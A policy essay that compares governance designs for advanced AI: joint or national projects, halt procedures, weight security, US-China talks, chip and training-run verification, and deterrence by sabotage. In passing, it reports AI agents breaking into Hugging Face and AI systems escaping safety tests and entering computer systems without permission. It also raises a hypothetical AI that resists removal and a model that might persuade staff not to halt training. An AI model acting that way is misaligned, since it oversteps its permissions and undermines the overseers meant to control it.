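A private company is the least likely developer to end up governing, because its own government has an army and could take the company over. Forethought nevertheless prefers a government-led project. A company's AGI would by default answer to its chief executive or its board, so if the company escaped government control, the result might be close to a dictatorship. If the government stepped in before that happened, it would probably act in a hurry and without its allies.

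A government that developed advanced AI alone would have no higher authority to restrain it. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but it might not give in. If one member of a coalition turned authoritarian, the other members could resist it. However, outsiders would find a coalition harder to restrain than a single country, because it would have more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain.

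Forethought would limit the coalition to democracies, partly because the United States would never give the whole world an equal say. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from there to all of humanity multiplies it by much less. This is a strange way to count because it makes excluding more than seven billion people look like a minor flaw. The nine founding countries in its plan have less than a tenth of the world's population.

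Votes would be weighted, but each member's share would be fixed, because if votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Forethought acknowledges that fixed votes would become less fair as real populations changed. The arrangement would also be temporary, because people could design a better one later with AGI's help. The benefits promised to outsiders would give them less reason to steal the model weights or bomb the data centres.

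These arguments support designing a project with this danger in mind, but Forethought doesn't claim they settle whether to have one. As a direct safeguard, its draft treaty adds that the AI's constitution should prevent loyalty to any single country or person. Someone would still have to check that the finished model followed that constitution.

### Who could stop the work

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how oversight would work. It assumes that the American government runs the project alone, and it does not address concentration of power. A joint project could therefore copy many of the procedures but would have to change who carries them out.

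A board of technical experts would have to approve every training run at a new level of compute, and every new use of a model inside the project. As an example of how to appoint the board, the paper cites the one that oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, but Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress make the AI board's decisions binding. The AI board would judge only whether a step was technically safe, and elected politicians would decide what to do with the AI.

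The work would stop at several checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before staff began using the model, and before the model got new powers such as internet access. At each one, the technical team would present a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. American regulators already require something similar from designers of nuclear reactors, who must show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for a very capable AI, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project following these rules strictly would probably have to pause until researchers could calculate one.

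Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately by telling a designated officer. That officer would have no contact with the model, so the model couldn't persuade them to let the run continue. The person who called the halt might have an hour to justify it to the audit and risk teams, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. The president could order a halt through the same officer.

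A government could secretly ask one of its engineers to halt training by raising false alarms, but a one-hour halt every day would take up only about 4% of the training time, and colleagues would soon become suspicious. A more serious risk is that board members, who would come from different countries, might vote as their governments wished. A treaty could reduce this risk by forbidding them to take instructions from governments, as CERN's does for its staff, and by ensuring that no country appointed a majority.

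Private companies can stop quickly too, and OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But the decision belongs to executives whose company may lose customers if they stop. A one-country project would have no commercial rivals at home, though a president who wanted to beat China could put as much pressure on the staff.

### What legislatures, auditors and the public would see

Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who measure risk from those who manage it. A monitoring team would estimate the chance of each kind of catastrophe at every checkpoint but have no say in how to respond, because a manager who has promised a result by a deadline has a reason to find that the risk is low. An internal audit team would test whether the safety measures worked, perhaps under a special inspector general with the power to demand records. Employees who disagreed with a decision could take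 it to an expert panel through a representative, without giving their names.

Congress already gets reports from the Pentagon's inspector general twice a year, and the public gets a version without the secrets within 60 days. That schedule is slow for AI, because if something went wrong just after one report, the public might not learn of it for eight months. By then, at the current rate of progress, models could be doing tasks more than four times as long. The board and the president would need a faster channel. American intelligence agencies built one for urgent warnings in 1959, and within a year it cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

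A joint project would have no single legislature to report to. Each parliament might see only what its own government chose to pass on, unless the treaty created an inspector who could report to all of them. Even a single legislature may learn little. The Manhattan Project was funded through a secret account, which Belfield says the government hid from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president. Hiding a project from several parliaments would be harder, because each would have to approve its country's share of the cost.

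| | Private companies now | Hastings-Woodhouse's American project | Forethought's joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board | Mostly shareholders | The president, with the Senate's approval | Countries with more than 1% of the investment |
| Who can halt a training run | Executives | Any technical employee at first, then the board; also the president | Leaders of the founding countries, through off switches |
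| What legislators and auditors see | What the law requires, plus what the company chooses to share | Risk estimates, audit findings and an inspector general's reports | The draft treaty doesn't say |
| What the public learns | Mainly what the company publishes | Edited versions of the inspector general's reports | The draft treaty doesn't say |

The last column has the biggest gaps, and they would be easy to fill while governments were still negotiating. Auditors wouldn't necessarily need a copy of the model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the British government's AI institute supplied a biology test. Both went into a secure area of a computer where neither side could read the other's material. The test took less than two hours, but the model was GPT-2, which is tiny by current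 standards and already public. If the method works for frontier models, inspectors from every member country could test them without being able to copy them.

### Why model weights are hard to guard

Model weights are more useful to a thief than the plans of a uranium plant because they are the finished product. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a pocket-sized drive and would take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that thieves could strip out the safeguards and spread an unrestricted version.

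*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what it would take to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model's weights. It describes an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. To protect against this, the weights would stay inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection, and the computers would run only approved code. Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave. At a million bits a second, a two-terabyte model would take six months to copy out.

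According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed theft of a company's model weights by December 2025, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the strongest attackers. Companies promise only limited protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic security standard that covers criminals, employees, and only those government hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. So a joint project could be less secure than a national one but still more secure than a private company. Belfield ranks the three in that order.

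Adding partners usually creates more ways to steal the model's weights. If nine countries each held a complete copy, and each copy had an independent 10% chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 61%. But the number of copies and of people with access matters more than the number of countries. A hundred engineers from nine countries don't give a spy many more targets than a hundred from one, provided that all of them pass the same checks. Limiting the project to one nationality wouldn't rule out spying, since several of the Soviet Union's atomic spies were American.

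Companies already employ people from all over the world, with weaker vetting. Belfield points out that American law generally forbids companies to reject applicants for being foreign unless the government requires it. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting will be enough against a major intelligence service.

A joint project that spreads its computers over several countries, as Forethought proposes, may be unable to train one model across all its sites if the weights can leave a building only slowly or on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange updates by physical delivery once a day. The project could instead train each model at one site and send copies to the others, but thieves would then have more places to steal the weights from. Belfield would keep all the computers in the United States under American security,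 which would leave the partners with little protection against the Americans.

### What dividing the weights would prevent

Under Forethought's plan, each of the nine founders would hold only one part of the key, and a thief would need six parts. This would reduce the chance of theft in the example above from 61% to about one in 16,000. More partners can therefore make a stored model safer if each holds only a part. A company could also divide a key among its executives, but unlike the nine governments, they all work for the same employer.

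Researchers have also looked for ways to keep control divided during training and use, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls shared model governance. One approach is to calculate with numbers that stay encrypted or divided throughout. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) puts the extra computation for each multiplication at more than 24-fold for one method and more than 1,000-fold for another. Even at 24-fold, a 100-day training run would take more than six years.

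Martic and colleagues proposed giving each party some of the model's layers. Data would pass from one party to the next, so nobody could run the model alone. To test how well this protected the layers a party didn't hold, they erased one layer of a trained model and retrained it. In many cases, this restored full performance with about 40% as much training as the original model needed, and a more skilled thief might need less. That much retraining would deter a criminal gang, but it might not deter a government that already held most of a model.

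Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, added regular scrambling of the model's parts. Neighbouring parts change together, so the whole model keeps working, but a part copied on Monday no longer fits one copied on Tuesday. Rebuilding a model from mismatched parts took at least 60% as much training data as training from scratch, while the scrambling slowed training by only 1.6%. They tested the method on models with up to about a billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model. It also relies on no participant having more than a small share of the computers. In Forethought's plan, the United States would have half of them, so the method would fail against the member that the partners most want to restrain.

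Chips that decrypt the weights internally may not solve this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that someone with physical access could probably extract the secret key unless engineers hardened the chips considerably. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that developing chips that can measure and limit their own use would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of them into data centres would take another four years.

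Dividing the weights also does not protect the training methods, which engineers know from memory. Any four founders could also refuse to unlock a model that the others urgently needed.

### Bureaucracy and accountability

Joint decisions take longer, and Belfield expects that a project run by consensus would risk gridlock. Forethought tries to avoid this by giving the partners influence over only a few decisions and leaving daily management to the United States. That would work well for buying chips or repairing a cooling system, but if a routine decision turned out to be dangerous, the partners might find out only afterwards.

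Delay matters mainly when a rival is close behind. If the board took three weeks at each of four checkpoints, it would add 12 weeks to every model. A company could skip those weeks, but a one-country project with the same checkpoints would also lose them, so this delay comes from the oversight rather than from having partners. Partners add further delay when they argue about whose chips to buy.

Strict security would make hiring difficult. Belfield describes what staff at many government facilities put up with: questions about their finances, sex lives and drug use, permission slips for foreign conferences, and cramped rooms without windows or phones. Some jobs also require citizenship. Many excellent AI researchers would rather work elsewhere, and companies can offer them jobs. A national project would have the same rules as a joint one and fewer people to choose from, since it might admit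 only its country's citizens.

National hiring quotas are harder to defend. If every member could fill a fixed number of jobs, the project would sometimes have to pass over the best candidate. But engineers from several countries would be well placed to notice if one government tried to tamper with a model or start a secret training run, a safeguard that a single-country project would lack. The members could get much of this benefit while still hiring researchers on merit if they reserved places for each country on the audit and monitoring teams.

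A failing joint project may also be harder to end than a failing company or national project. Customers can leave a company that becomes slow or incompetent, and voters can turn against a national project. In a joint project, each government can blame the others, and none may want to be the first to admit that the money was wasted. ITER has survived an 18-year delay partly because leaving is so expensive. An AI treaty could require its members to vote every two years on whether to continue, with an independent audit published before each vote.

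## Would rival powers join or agree, and how could they check each other?

The United States and China matter most to any worldwide arrangement, and neither plans to build AI with the other. So far they have agreed to talk about its risks and warn each other about serious incidents. Leaders of 21 other countries have asked for more, including a possible international body. Nobody has offered to train a model jointly or share the results, so none of this is joint development. Rivals might still agree on common rules, but each would want to know whether the other was obeying them.

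### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September 2026. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The announcements otherwise nearly match. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another exchange in November, and a channel for reporting incidents.

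Neither text defines an incident. American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each country would tell the other. By mid-November, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

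Whether governments use a channel for reporting AI incidents depends on details such as which incidents they must report. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments wrote a convention requiring countries to report any radioactive release that could affect safety across a border, including when and where it happened. Nothing published so far shows whether the United States would have to tell China about an incident like the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

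Trump has said different things about going further. Hours before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot" (Reuters, *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI*, 2026). He also compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026), and on 29 September he said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).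 The next day he said the two countries would do "joint guardrails".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more specific. Before Shenzhen, he said he expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend a November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it wouldn't prevent either country from training a more capable model.

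China's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention guardrails or a military agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces this account from the state news agency Xinhua. In it, Xi calls for more coordination against AI's security risks and says AI must always remain under human control, while Trump asks for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Governments leave things out of such accounts for many reasons, so the omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, but a firm commitment would probably appear in both governments' accounts.

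Chinese officials have become more willing to discuss the worst dangers of AI. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit China to anything, but it is some evidence that China's leaders are aware of the problem.

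### What the 21 countries asked for

On 22 September the Dutch government published a statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany's chancellor and the prime ministers of Norway, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the signatories. The signatories cite recent cases of AI systems escaping safety tests and getting into real computer systems without permission.

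The statement calls on companies to test models before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also proposes that UN members consider creating a body to set standards, verify compliance and convene countries when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Stanciuc notes that Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, so his absence may not mean much. The American refusal is a bigger obstacle. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

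The signatories couldn't inspect an American or Chinese laboratory without those governments' consent. They could require tests before a model went on sale in their own countries, and Germany and the Netherlands both make equipment that advanced chip factories need. But tests before sale would miss a dangerous model that a company never sold abroad or used only for its own research.

### Why rivals might accept rules but not a shared laboratory

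A shared laboratory would require the leading country to give away some of its lead. Trump made this objection: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". The country that was behind would worry about joining a project that its rival had designed and mostly controlled. Each would also suspect the other of keeping its best engineers and a large reserve of chips at home.

Both would worry about theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, says that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has people or access inside them. Outsiders can't check this. An official who believed it might conclude that a joint laboratory would make spying even easier. The official could also conclude that secrecy is already failing, so sharing would give away less than it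 appears to, but people who fear spies seldom reason this way.

Agreeing to rules requires less trust than sharing a laboratory, because a country can stop obeying the rules if its rival breaks them. If China broke a limit on training, American companies would still have their chips, staff and methods, and could start a large training run within days. But the United States could never take back the methods that Chinese engineers had learned in a joint laboratory before leaving it.

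The terms would still affect who gained. Finke assumes that the United States is seven months ahead. If both countries accepted a ceiling at the level of the best American model, China would reach it seven months later and the American lead would disappear. If both instead suspended frontier work for a year, the lead would still be about seven months when they restarted. The leader should therefore prefer a suspension and the follower a ceiling. Trump has said that China wants to "stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", which is a reasonable suspicion about a ceiling but a much weaker objection to a suspension.

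China also has reasons to be suspicious. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could easily read that as evidence that any American safety proposal was meant to keep China behind. Each country sees the other as the problem, according to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

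### An inspectorate instead of a laboratory

Some people who worry a great deal about advanced AI see a "CERN for AI" as a distraction, because a laboratory that trailed the leading developers wouldn't restrain them. They would start with red lines, such as a ban on AI that copies itself onto other people's computers, and then set up an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

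Starting with a general agreement or an agency and adding strict obligations later has worked before. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on chemicals. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of the main ones, and later amendments phased them out. The IAEA opened in 1957, but most countries did not have to accept inspection of all their nuclear material until after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970.

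An AI inspectorate would start with some support from the industry. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have called for something like the IAEA, and Dario Amodei has said he could imagine a worldwide treaty with enforcement. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. Each company was left to choose its own thresholds, and an inspectorate would have to set them instead.

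Supporters of a joint project reply that rules alone would not stop companies from racing. With a limit on training compute, companies would compete to build the most capable model just below the limit. They would also compete to get as close as possible to any banned ability, because a company that stopped well short would lose customers. The reward for winning would be no smaller, and Gan's model of racing laboratories suggests that this reward can cause much of the danger.

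The harm from companies racing up to the line depends on where governments draw it. The harm is limited if they draw it well below the dangerous level and inspectors can enforce it. But if nobody knows where the danger starts, companies would be racing towards it with the inspectors' approval, and a joint project with authority to stop early would be safer.

However, governments could start building an inspectorate before deciding whether they also want a laboratory, because an exclusive project would need inspectors anyway.

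### Counting the chips

If a treaty limited how many operations a developer may use to train a model, inspectors would first want to know how many advanced chips each country has. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, and sellers can record each chip's serial number and destination.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country declared a million chips but had secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1%, an inspector who asked to see 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

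That method can't find chips that were never on the list. A silicon wafer holds about 60 of the largest AI chips, so a factory could make 10,000 from a few hundred wafers even if many of the chips were defective. Large factories process tens of thousands of wafers a month. Inspectors would have to watch production, including in China. Sales records will cover a smaller share of China's chips as its own industry grows. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the American H200 chips they are allowed to buy, because China is trying to develop its own.

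Current records of AI chips are so poor that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, could only estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024.

### Watching the data centres

Large data centres are easier to find. An advanced chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the cooling units and electrical substations. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the size of the largest American sites.

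How well this works depends on the treaty's limit. A four-month run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations takes about 100,000 chips, but one of 10<sup>26</sup> takes only 10,000. Those need about 14 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres and factories use. Lowering the limit as algorithms improve therefore makes violations harder to find from space.

Inspectors who find a data centre would also need to work out what its chips are doing. During conventional training, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer's question on its own. Inspectors could measure the traffic between groups of chips, or require operators to limit the capacity of the cables between them.

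Training a model is getting harder to distinguish from serving customers. In reinforcement learning, now an important stage of training, a model spends much of its time producing answers that a computer then scores, which can look a lot like ordinary customer use from outside. A developer could also disguise the pattern of traffic or electricity use, so these measurements are more useful for raising suspicion than for settling a dispute.

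### Checking a training run without seeing the model

An inspector who wanted to know exactly what a training run had done could ask for the code, data and weights, but no developer would hand those to a rival. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to check the run without giving the inspector copies of them.

During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. For each saved version, it gives the inspectors a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing a single weight would change the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. The developer therefore can't secretly change its record of the run later.

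The inspectors later choose some of the intervals at random. For each one, the developer loads the saved weights and data onto an offline computer that both sides trust and repeats that training. If the result matches the next saved version, the developer's account of that interval is probably true. The computer outputs only whether they match, and the two sides then erase the computer.

Suppose a developer divided its run into 1,000 intervals and lied about 50 of them. Repeating 60 intervals chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one lie, and would add only about 6% to the computing required. In practice, repeating an honestly reported interval may not give exactly the same result, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. If inspectors tolerate small differences, a developer can try to keep its false reports within that tolerance.

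The developer might also leave some training unreported, for example by training one model for the inspectors and another on the same chips at night. Shavit proposes that the chips record occasional snapshots of the weights they are working on, so that inspectors can look for any that don't belong to a declared run. Such chips would need secure hardware that someone with physical access couldn't alter. Ansari cites an estimate that developing suitable chips and installing enough of them could take more than five years.

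Parts of this verification work today on small models. In a related example, Anthropic and Britain's AI institute ran a private test of GPT-2, but they did not check how the model had been trained. No government has verified a rival's frontier training run.

### Sending inspectors

Inspectors can check serial numbers, read electricity meters, look for undeclared cables and interview staff. They need permission to do this but no new technology, and governments would have to decide whether to limit visits to declared sites.

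Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing wrong. After the war, they discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings at a site they had been visiting. In response, the IAEA got governments to negotiate a stronger agreement that requires countries that sign it to give inspectors more information and access to more places.

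AI inspectors would also have to work faster than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a country could turn it into a bomb in weeks. A site with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 12 days, so a monthly visit could miss it entirely. Inspectors might have to stay permanently. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for 13 years and checked what came out of the gate, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

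| Method | Usable in 2026? | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Partly, from sales records and spot checks | Smuggle chips or make them secretly |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Yes, for very large sites | Use smaller or disguised sites |
| Measuring traffic between chips | In trials and with the operator's help | Make training look like ordinary use |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Only on a small scale | Leave some runs or chips out of the record |
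| Visits and interviews | Yes, if governments consent | Keep inspectors away from secret sites |

A treaty using only today's verification methods could probably detect a huge undeclared data centre. It would have little chance of detecting a smaller secret training run, or a better algorithm developed by a few people at a declared site. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to find some of what it missed. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that even a purely American project have a team working on verification, partly with other countries, so that the tools exist if the government decides it wants an agreement.

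### How two nuclear rivals tested their tools together

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument over nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States didn't ratify it for 16 years, largely because American officials thought they couldn't measure Soviet tests accurately and suspected some were over the limit.

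Part of the trouble was that the hard, old rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carried seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada. An analyst who used the Nevada scale could overestimate a 150-kiloton Soviet test by a factor of about three. The Soviets still wanted to rely on seismometers, but the Americans preferred to bury a cable beside the bomb. The shock wave would crush the cable, and the Americans could calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable got shorter.

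Neither government would simply accept the other's method, and instruments placed close to a bomb might pick up clues about its design. In December 1987 the two countries agreed to plan a Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The teams tried both methods and used safeguards to keep the equipment from revealing anything about the weapons. In June 1990 the two presidents signed new rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force that December.

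The experiment took nine months to organise, and each side learned what the other's instruments could and couldn't detect. The rivals could do this without designing a bomb together or being on friendly terms. Private scientists had prepared the way in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the Soviet test site.

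American and Chinese engineers could try something similar with AI. Each country could train a small, public model on older chips while a visiting team tried to work out how large the training run was and whether the record of it was complete. The hosts could also hide a second run to see whether the visitors found it. Using 1,000 chips for a month at $3 an hour each would cost a little over $2 million. Bessent already expects the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing models, so the subject would fit into those talks.

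Such an experiment would be easier to arrange than a treaty, but a successful trial at a site both governments had chosen would reveal little about sites they didn't know existed. Hidden sites are a harder problem than they were in 1988. A large underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so a country can hardly hide one, but a training run produces no comparable signal.

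### Deterrence without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a way for rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, others would sabotage the attempt, and because every country would know this, none would try. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

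The sabotage would start small. Spies could find out what a project was doing, and hackers or insiders could then spoil a training run. If that failed, a country might attack the power supply or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance and build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack is less likely to turn into a wider war.

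The argument is partly a warning to the United States. A national crash programme "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide", according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, but China might respond with a cyberattack. The same warning would apply to an American-led coalition that banned frontier development elsewhere and left China out. Spreading the coalition's data centres over nine countries would make them harder to destroy but would also bring more countries into any conflict.

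Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) question whether governments could tell when a rival was close to a decisive advantage, and whether sabotage would set the rival back for long. Unlike a nuclear attack, a bid for superintelligence could look like an ordinary commercial training run until very late. Governments would therefore risk either waiting too long for proof or attacking a harmless project.

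The damage might also be temporary. If an attack destroyed 80,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, the remaining 20,000 could still do a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 58 days instead of 12. If the developer had finished training and kept copies of the weights elsewhere, bombing the data centre wouldn't destroy the model. Each side would therefore have reasons to hide its work, move it underground or finish it quickly, any of which would make the other side more nervous.

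Hendrycks and colleagues have a point that some deterrence exists even if nobody designs it. Both countries can hack each other and have thought about how to respond to a rival's breakthrough. But a threat of sabotage does not prevent an accident in a project that nobody attacked. It also depends on knowing what the rival is doing, as a treaty would. Two governments that could check each other's data centres would be safer under either arrangement, since they would be less likely to attack by mistake.

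### What might change governments' minds

Most authors expect governments to do little more until something frightens them. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow in June 1963 and a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. An AI system that shut down hospitals in several countries, or escaped and resisted attempts to remove it, might have a similar effect.

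The incidents of summer 2026 were a mild version of this. The statement by 21 countries refers to such incidents, and a few days later the United States and China announced their channel. But the incidents caused limited damage, and no government responded by limiting training. A worse accident might not lead to cooperation either. If Americans blamed a Chinese model, Congress could demand tighter chip controls and faster American development. Two governments are more likely to draw the same conclusion if the accident harms both of them or each has had a frightening failure of its own.

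The United States could also become more willing to cooperate if its lead shrank. Trump's objection to working with China rests on the claim that the United States is far ahead, so it would be much weaker if Chinese models caught up. The race models are a reason to worry about close races, but a country that expects to lose its lead has more to gain from limits that bind everyone. The United States made a similar calculation about satellites in 1964, when it got control under an interim treaty by promising its partners more say in a permanent one.

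Research might persuade governments even without an accident. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a project's leaders to watch whether methods for reducing deception and cheating by AI keep working as models get larger. If the methods stop working, a government that had planned to win the race might decide that nobody could win it safely. Governments would find it easier to act on such evidence if they had agreed beforehand on what would count, as Forethought's plan for a one-month pause requires.

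The next opportunities are a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and then Britain's G20 presidency. A crisis could come at any time, and the best preparation may be to have a draft agreement ready. Governments adopted the convention on reporting nuclear accidents only five months after Chernobyl, partly because IAEA experts had published guidelines on the subject the year before.
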